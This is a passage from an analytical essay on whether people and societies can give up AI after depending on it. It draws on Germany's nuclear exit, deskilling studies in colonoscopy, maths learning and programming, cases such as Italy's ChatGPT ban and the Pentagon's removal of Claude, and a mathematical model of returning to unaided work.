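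Undoing the exit looks much harder than delaying it was, because all the reactors are now at some stage of decommissioning. The second of Philippsburg's two reactors closed at the end of 2019. Demolition began there within weeks, and the owner expects the whole job to take 10 to 15 years.

In June 2026, a group of former plant managers and other experts wrote to the German government that the recently closed plants could restart (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). They cited a report by the Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concludes that up to 14 reactors could run again if dismantling stops in January 2027. The managers admitted that the plants' current owners have no interest in restarting them, which they blamed on electricity market rules. A German commentator argues in *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*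 that even a restart within four years would cost more than it was worth.

The letter gives mixed evidence on whether Germany has kept its nuclear skills. It describes trained people as still available in Germany, and it points to reactors of German or similar design in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina, where staff still practise what German operators have stopped doing. But it also asks the government to protect know-how at manufacturers and in education, and calls restarting the plants essential for keeping expertise in the country, which implies that the expertise is at risk. Operators who left in 2023 could probably retrain quickly, but a supplier that has closed its production line may have no former staff left to rehire.

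The government has expressed regret over the exit but has not reversed it. Friedrich Merz called the final closures a "black day for Germany" as opposition leader, and in January 2026, as chancellor, he called the exit a serious strategic mistake. But he governs with the Social Democrats, who oppose nuclear power, and Germany had no active plan in 2026 to restart or replace its reactors. The Central News Agency's *歐洲能源變局* (2026) reports that the far-right party AfD proposed a restart in March 2026 and met strong resistance from veterans of the anti-nuclear movement.

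Other countries have reconsidered leaving nuclear power at different stages. Belgium passed an exit law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025, while it still had working reactors. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, most people who voted in a referendum wanted to restart it, but too few took part for the result to count. Italy closed its last reactor in 1990 and now wants nuclear power back, but it would have to build new plants. Spain planned to follow Germany, and pro-nuclear parties won its election in November 2026, although energy wasn't the main issue. Changing course is easiest before the last plant closes, and after a few decades it requires building new plants.

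### What carries over to AI

Germany's exit is good evidence that a society can give up a technology built into daily life when something else does the same job. Some uses of AI also have substitutes. A company that filters spam with a large AI model could switch to simpler software, and its staff might not notice. But in many jobs the only substitute for AI is a person who can do the work, and a government can't order experienced programmers the way it can order wind turbines.

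Germany also lost skills by leaving nuclear power, and a country that gave up advanced AI would likewise lose AI engineers it might want back if it had made a mistake. But it could restart a stored model far sooner than anyone could rebuild a reactor. That makes giving up AI less risky for a country that is unsure whether to do it, but also makes it much easier for a later government to bring AI back.

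## What happens to people's skills when AI is taken away

Several research teams have now tested how well people work unaided after using AI. Their results are easy to misread, because people can do badly without AI for quite different reasons:

- Their skills have eroded, because they stopped practising.
- They never acquired the skill, because AI did the work while they should have been learning.
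- They still have the skill, but they are slow for a few days without a familiar tool.

People may score poorly on a test on their first morning without AI because they are slow without it, because their skills are rusty, or because they never learned those skills. The score alone can't distinguish these causes, but they affect how hard withdrawal would be. Slowness should pass by itself. Someone with a rusty skill needs practice, while someone who never learned it needs a teacher and perhaps years of training.

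### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly measured doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covered four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths that could turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

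The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after. Before AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648. If the doctors really had got worse, they were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found them. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. The researchers had assumed that experienced doctors would be less affected, according to The Hospitalist.

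But the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that the heavier workload could have caused the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

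The patients differed too. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Detection still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

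Lost skill alone does not easily explain the results from the days with AI. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors working without it had already got worse. But we would also expect detection to fall both with and without AI if doctors were in more of a hurry or the new patients had fewer growths.

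Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, offer another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may spend less effort scanning the picture and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This makes no difference to a patient examined without AI, but a doctor who has shifted their attention can probably shift it back faster than a doctor whose ability to spot growths has declined can recover it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials. They also pointed to aviation, where heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

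A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), found no decline at a single Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some loss of skill.

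These studies may also have measured the wrong skill. A letter on the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma is a poor measure of how well that doctor protects patients.

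### After the software was removed

The Polish and Japanese centres kept their AI, so neither study shows what happens after it is withdrawn. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that tested this. Thirteen doctors at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three series, the first before they had AI, the second with it, and the third after it was removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

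| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After it was taken away, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but by then their patients were older, and older patients have more polyps. The remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for such differences.

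The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have got used to waiting for its marks, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would be very good news for anyone who wants societies to remain able to give up AI.

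Their trial can't confirm it, though. The Norwegian doctors did no unaided examinations during the middle phase, so they may have got worse and recovered, or never got worse at all. The sample was also small, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI.

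Colonoscopy is a mild test of how AI affects skill because doctors still do most of the work themselves. The software marks suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor steers the camera, looks at the bowel and removes the growths. A programmer who hands whole tasks to an AI agent gets far less practice.

People who have stopped practising a skill altogether may relearn it faster than they first learned it. In the nineteenth century, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and found that relearning them a month later took him about a fifth less time. Memorising syllables is very different from practising medicine or programming, so his figure doesn't tell us how fast a professional would recover. Cuba's older farmers are a more practical example, since they still knew enough about oxen to teach others decades after tractors had replaced most of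 the animals.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

People can relearn a skill only if they learned it in the first place. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI interferes with that initial learning, in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, teachers reviewed a maths topic the class had already covered, and students then practised it for 90 minutes. They did this for four topics, according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to practise with a plain chatbot, a tutoring version, or only textbooks and notes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but the tutoring version used advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

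Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that during practice, students with a plain chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with an AI tutor did 127% better. When everyone then took an exam without AI, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without it, while the tutor group scored about the same as them.

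The plain chatbot harmed students' learning because most of them asked it for the answer. The tutor avoided most of this harm, but the very large advantage it gave students in practice disappeared in the exam. How well people work with AI is therefore a very poor guide to what they can do without it. The students who had used AI didn't seem to realise this, and they overestimated how much they had learned.

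PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the plain chatbot gave the correct answer only 51% of the time and that students often copied its mistakes. Some of the harm may have come from studying wrong solutions. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, which would remove that source of harm but give students even less reason to solve problems themselves.

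It is hard to say what years of this would do. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. A student who did all their homework this way might fall much further behind, or might change their habits after a few bad exams.

### Programmers learning something new

Adults at work also have to keep learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who already programmed in Python and gave them two tasks using a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on the library without AI.

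The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. Anthropic's summary gives the second figure as 67%, but 65% better fits the gap reported in the paper, which is 4.15 points out of 27. Anthropic employs Tamkin and supported Shen's work through a fellowship. The AI group finished only slightly faster, and the difference could be due to chance. The AI group's scores were furthest behind on debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to solve them. People need debugging skills to check the code that AI writes.

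How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four participants had it write everything, and they finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others kept asking it to fix or check their code, and they were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and averaged 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, the same as the group without AI. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%.

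These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able, so telling everyone to ask for explanations might help less than these scores suggest. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, because users don't have to think through a question before the agent does the work.

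The researchers also had trouble keeping people away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were meant to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. Some paid volunteers wouldn't give up AI for an hour, so an employer or a government that bans it should expect to need some way of checking.

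### Four days without a language model

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers the first few days without language models. The researchers asked eleven heavy users in South Korea to give up the models for four working days, and left one out of the analysis for not following the rules. Six of the other ten were students, and the rest included a junior software developer, a DJ and a private English teacher. Participants kept a diary of the moments when they wanted to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

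They mostly reported that tasks took more effort. Searching the web felt like hard work, because they had to think up keywords and piece together the results. They were reluctant to ask other people for help in case it was a burden. Several lowered their standards. One graduate student, for example, stopped polishing the English in her emails to her professor. Others put tasks off until the study was over, or dropped them. They tended to underestimate how long things would take, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work late.

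But participants also saw some benefits in working without AI. They understood their work better when they had to build the reasoning themselves, and they felt the results were their own. Two who asked other people for help found them more useful than a language model. Having less time also made some of them think about which parts of their job mattered most, and they realised they had been handing some of those parts to AI.

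Some participants doubted that they had the skills to work without AI. One student said she would have refused to take part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A longer break from AI wouldn't fix either problem unless the two also used the time to learn.

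It is unclear whether a permanent withdrawal would be harder or easier than these four days. The participants could postpone work because they knew AI was coming back. On the other hand, four days gave them little time to adapt, and the researchers had picked people who relied heavily on AI. Some of their discomfort came from feeling that they were falling behind everyone who still used it. That would matter less if a whole country stopped at once, as Italy did when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, although foreign competitors would still have AI.

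### Experienced people and newcomers

These studies suggest that experienced people have a fairly good chance of returning to unaided work. The Norwegian doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies found about as many polyps after losing AI as before they got it, and they apparently needed no retraining. Even if the Polish result is entirely correct and those doctors did get worse, they could still do the job, and found adenomas in more than a fifth of their patients.

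This protection covers only what people already know. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, even participants with more than seven years of programming experience scored lower if they had used AI, because the library was new to them too. Programming tools change constantly, so someone who learned to program in 2015 and lets AI handle every new tool from now on will still know how to work unaided in 2040, but mostly with obsolete tools. Older workers' skills should stay useful for longer in fields that change slowly.

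Newcomers are at greater risk, but there is less evidence about them. The less experienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had learned the basics without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who used AI from the beginning of their training later did better on measures of quality than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. Still, it fits the results from the Turkish tutor and from the programmers who asked for explanations, which suggest that people can learn with AI if it leaves them enough of the work to do.

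Where AI does prevent people from learning a skill, losing the AI means training them from the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study that found trainees needed about 325 colonoscopies in male patients, or 539 in female patients, to reach adequate detection. Trainees also need an experienced doctor to supervise them at first, so a hospital whose doctors had never worked without AI would have to find supervisors elsewhere.

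This problem would grow slowly. Suppose that careers last forty years, that a profession takes on the same number of people every year, and that from 2025 onwards no new entrant learns to work without AI. By 2045 half of the profession would be unable to work unaided, and the last people who could teach them would retire around 2065. If the profession waited until 2060 to give up AI, it would have only a few teachers left, all close to retirement. Real training won't be that bad everywhere.

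## Organisations and governments that have withdrawn an AI or automated system

An organisation that gives up an AI system faces problems beyond the skills of its staff. Somebody has to order the withdrawal and find a replacement, customers still expect the work on time, and people who liked the system may try to keep it. Few such withdrawals have happened so far. An accounting firm dropped a program that did a difficult task for its staff, Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks, the US military removed the AI model it relied on for classified work, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew a popular model from its users.

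### An accounting firm that had forgotten the task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews to describe an unnamed Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees.

The task was to track the value of clients' buildings, vehicles and machines as they age. Accountants spread the loss in value over several years, once for the client's accounts and again for its taxes. Finnish rules for accounts and taxes differ, so someone has to keep reconciling the two sets of figures. If nobody does, the gap grows every year and its source gets harder to trace.

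For at least seven years, a specialised program did nearly all of this. The accountants typed in what each item had cost and how it should lose value, and the program produced a finished tax form. It followed rules its makers had written, so it wasn't AI in the current sense, but it was very reliable. The accountants were legally responsible for the forms, yet they stopped checking them. When the tax office had a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the program supplied. The firm had appointed one person to keep up with the rules and teach the others, but another accountant remembered not paying attention during the training, because the program would handle any changes.

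In 2015 the firm's top managers replaced this program and the main accounting system with a single new system. They wanted simpler software and weren't trying to reduce automation. The managers didn't realise how much the old program did, and the accountants couldn't tell them because they didn't fully know either. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the firm, quotes an accountant who recalled that the planners had left out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be the step that matched the two sets of figures.

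The firm's designated expert disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had matched them since the switch, because the accountants hadn't known the program was doing it.

The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports in time to avoid sanctions. The accountants pleaded to have the automation back, but their managers felt accountants should have this skill themselves. The accountants could still open old client records in the discontinued program, so they relearned the skill by copying its tax forms into spreadsheets and working backwards to see how it had calculated each figure. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions for whoever came next.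 The firm ran workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Some of them were out of practice, while others were learning the skill for the first time. One accountant had done the work by hand before the program was introduced, but another had joined at about the same time as the program and had never needed to learn.

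This evidence comes from people's recollections at a single firm. The researchers didn't test anyone's skill, and only a few interviewees had used both systems. Still, it is fairly encouraging that these accountants relearned a complicated task within a couple of years while continuing to do their jobs.

But they had help that an organisation giving up advanced AI might lack. The consultants understood the task because writing rules for a program requires understanding what it has to do. A company that trains a general AI model doesn't need to know anything about Finnish tax forms, so it couldn't teach its former customers the task. The old program was also nearly always right, so its past work provided good examples to learn from. And only one firm needed help. If every accounting firm in Finland had switched off its software in the same month, there would have been far too few consultants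 and teachers.

Nobody at the firm found a way to keep using the old program, but the withdrawal didn't fully last. Once the accountants had relearned the task, the firm tried to add some automation to the new system. Their manager was glad that they understood the work again but thought profit margins in accounting were too thin for so much manual work.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

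The ban was sudden and applied to a whole country, so economists could compare Italy with its neighbours. They used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published a first estimate while the ban was still in force. They replaced it a year later with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, then looked at a longer period. Their results seem to contradict each other:

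| Study | Developers | Period | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | first two working days of the ban | about 50% fewer developers with an employer or other affiliation released software |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | first four working days of the ban | no systematic change in experienced developers' overall output, and more output from less experienced ones |
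| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it | output down 6.4% |

The 50% figure covers only releases, which are versions of a program that are ready for other people to download. About 2.4% of the developers in this group published one on any given day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points, or half. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant fall in the developers' total activity on GitHub or in the code they submitted, and no effect on developers who listed no affiliation. The difference in releases disappeared over the next three working days, so some developers may just have released their software a few days late.

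In their first version, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost time finding ways round the ban. Italians searched Google more often for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In the later version, they call this evidence tentative and point out that guides to evading the ban appeared online and that developers had other AI tools. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, still worked, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. The ban therefore removed one product, and nobody knows how many Italians stopped using AI.

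The large drop in output disappeared in an analysis with more than four times as many developers and measures that covered more than releases. Experienced developers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to do any productive work on GitHub during the first two working days, and the quality of their work also rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been slowing these people down with wrong answers that they couldn't easily spot. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so a ban today probably wouldn't help beginners in the same way, at least in the short run.

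By contrast, Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped the productivity of less experienced developers most. They argue that a few days is too short to judge, because software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They also found that developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% during the ban. When ChatGPT returned, developers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

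A longer period is better for estimating the effect of a lasting ban, but it leaves more time for Italy to diverge from its neighbours for unrelated reasons. The 6.4% loss is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so regular users probably lost more. But ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when the ban began. Hardly anyone could have forgotten how to program in that time, and firms hadn't yet arranged jobs around ChatGPT. Italy's experience suggests that losing a new and optional tool for a month does fairly little harm.

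### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US military had gone much further in building its work around one AI model. Anthropic's Claude was the first model approved for classified military networks. It became part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Claude helped sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a summary of a BBC report.

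On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also barred military contractors from doing business with the company, effective immediately. The military couldn't stop using the technology that quickly. Trump gave it six months, until about the end of August, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

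Even six months looked short to people who knew the systems. In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build many of the workflows inside Maven, so it would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. The military also has to certify new systems before using them on classified networks. One contractor expected this to take months, and the head of a security company thought it could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

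Many of the people who had to carry out the order didn't want to. Some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others complied because they feared for their careers. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, one of the few reported examples from this dispute of people working without AI again.

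Some parts of the military moved faster. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that by 20 March the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in Maven. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that the Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September.

The Pentagon missed the deadline anyway. On 10 September Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

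But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. The military may have kept using Claude in other systems after removing it from Maven, but Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries the BBC's report in Spanish, describes Maven as the system through which the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence.

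Officials confirmed to the BBC that the military had stopped using Claude. The removal had taken about seven months. A former defence official told the BBC that removing such a deeply embedded system was bound to be painful. Nobody has explained why the Pentagon overran by more than a month, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). The technical work alone may explain the delay, but uncertainty in the courts probably added to it by giving reluctant staff a reason to wait. Judges disagreed about whether the blacklisting was lawful, and an appeals court upheld it only on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

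Newer models from OpenAI and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced Claude in Maven. Michael said that troops liked the new ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer said on television that the change hadn't hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to be positive, since Michael was defending his department's decision and Palantir sells Maven to the military. But in March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of how well Maven worked before and after the change.

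One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was mostly complaining about the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which didn't allow staff to build AI agents or use AI inside their email, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the replacements than it seems. Claude might not have helped much on the same platform.

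Michael thought that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever made it. This seems right, since exchanging one model for another took seven months even though the Pentagon had several months' notice, close substitutes and authority over its own staff. Anthropic wasn't trying to cut it off early either. Its chief executive had said that he didn't want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations.

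The Pentagon was changing suppliers, though, and using more AI overall. Another official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. If the Pentagon had removed AI from Maven altogether, analysts would have had to go through the images themselves, and nobody has tested whether enough of them can still do that fast enough.

### GPT-4o and its users

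On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. GPT-5 was more capable by most measures, but many users were furious. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, while others had become attached to its warm manner and felt they had lost a companion.

OpenAI gave in the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying users could have GPT-4o back. The model returned within a week. Altman later admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work.

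OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so despite new protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure understates the model's popularity, because people with free accounts hadn't been able to choose it since August. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people. Those with the technical knowledge could still use the model for a while through OpenAI's paid service for programmers.

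The users who protested in August had little need to evade the withdrawal, because they could threaten to stop paying the company that had ordered it. A government would be less exposed to that threat but would have to worry about voters. The withdrawal of GPT-4o also shows that a substitute can do the same work and still leave people unhappy. A country that replaced AI companions with human company might find that many users rejected the exchange, even if it was good for them.

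### School bans

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These are partial withdrawals, and they apply to the people most at risk of never learning to work without AI.

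There doesn't seem to be any good evidence yet on how many students comply with the bans. Schools can block AI on their own computers and make students write essays in class, but they have little control over phones and homework. Even some of Shen and Tamkin's paid adult participants broke the rule against using AI, and teenagers with homework to finish are unlikely to comply more often. The bans may still protect some learning if teachers move the important practice into the classroom.

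No society that needed AI has yet given it up. Italian programmers, American soldiers and ChatGPT's users could all turn to another model. The accountants had to do the work themselves, but they lost only one program, and other people in their country still knew how to do the work it had done.

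## Mathematical models of whether a population can return from AI

Researchers have no real case of a society that depends on AI trying to give it up, so they use mathematical models to work out what might happen. Most of the models published in 2026 describe the same loop. People use AI because it does better than they can, they lose skill because they use it, and the loss makes AI look even better. The models differ on how hard it is to escape this loop, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about how people relearn skills. Hardly anyone has checked those assumptions against data.

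### Lambiotte's model

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) asks when a population that relies on AI would go back to working without it. Everyone in his model does the same task. The value of a person's unaided work equals their skill, *s*, which ranges from 0 (no skill) to 1 (expert). AI-assisted work has the same value, *b*, whoever does it. If *b* = 0.6, it is worth 60% as much as an expert's unaided work.

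Skill changes with practice, at a speed *L*:

- Without AI, skill rises at the rate *L* × (1 − *s*).
- With AI, skill falls at the rate *L* × *s*.

At an average rate *R*, each person looks at another randomly chosen person and may copy their way of working. The chance of copying is ½ + (*k*/2) × (the other person's payoff − their own), where *k* measures how much people respond to payoffs. When *k* is close to 0, they copy almost at random. People see only others' current payoffs. An AI user who copies a successful expert gets the expert's way of working but not the expert's skill.

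If *x* is the share of people who use AI, and *h* is the average skill of those who don't, these rules give

rate of change of *x* = *R* × *k* × *x* × (1 − *x*) × (*b* − *h*)

AI use therefore grows when *b* is above *h* and shrinks when *b* is below it. In a population of experts, *h* is 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is above 1, the threshold of adoption.

The threshold of return is lower. Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost all their skill, and one person stops. Lambiotte calls her a holdout. Unlike the migrants who brought the kayak back to the Polar Inuit, she starts with no skill, and after a time *t* without AI her skill is 1 − e^(−*Lt*). Nearly everyone she might copy uses AI, so she is always at risk of switching back, but AI users sometimes copy her too. If copying were completely random, she would convert one person on average before switching back. She converts more than one,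 and unaided work spreads, only if her average skill while she is a holdout is above *b*.

That average is easy to work out when people copy almost at random. She then gives up at the rate *R*/2, and her average skill is *L*/(*L* + *R*/2). Writing *r* for 2*L*/*R*, which compares the speed of relearning with the speed of switching, this becomes

threshold of return = *r*/(1 + *r*)

With *r* = 0.4, the threshold is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Most of Lambiotte's calculations use *k* = 0.8, which raises the threshold to 0.32 because the least skilled holdouts give up first and those who remain are better than average. In his simulations, 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users became unable to bring the population back from AI at some value of *b* between 0.30 and 0.34.

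If AI is worth 0.6, experts would never adopt it, since their own work is worth 1. But people who already depend on it won't go back, because 0.6 is well above 0.32. Each of them therefore earns 40% less than they could if they all relearned the job.

### How fast people relearn, and how long they persist

The value of *r* matters a great deal. This table applies the formula for almost random copying to some illustrative cases. Relearning time is the time a person needs to regain 63% of a lost skill.

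| Relearning time | How often people reconsider | *r* | Threshold of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | every week | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 5 years | every month | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 years | every 10 years | 4 | 0.80 |

If a job takes years to relearn and people reconsider every month whether to use AI, AI has to become almost worthless before they go back to doing the job themselves. If they stick with each decision for ten years, they go back once AI's work is worth less than 80% of an expert's. Persistence helps because someone who keeps working without AI becomes skilled enough that others want to copy them.

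The speed at which people lose skill doesn't affect the threshold, because the holdout starts with no skill however fast she lost it. It does affect how easily a population becomes dependent. When *b* is 0.6 and skills have settled, the tipping point is 59% of people using AI if they lose skill as fast as they gain it. It falls to 48% if they lose skill twice as fast as they gain it, and rises to 71% if they lose it half as fast. AI tools that keep their users practising would therefore give a population more time before it becomes dependent, while better retraining would make return possible at a higher value of AI.

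Whether a population returns also depends on who has the skill. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70% of people used AI worth 0.6 and average skill was 0.6. Some returned to unaided work, while others ended up with everyone using AI. By his estimate of the boundary, a population returns if all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are experts, but not if 40% of the non-users and 69% of the AI users are, although average skill is the same in both cases. Skill counts about three times as much when a non-user has it, because other people can see what it earns, while an AI user's skill is hidden and shrinking. A country that tested only its workers' average unaided ability could badly misjudge its chances of returning.

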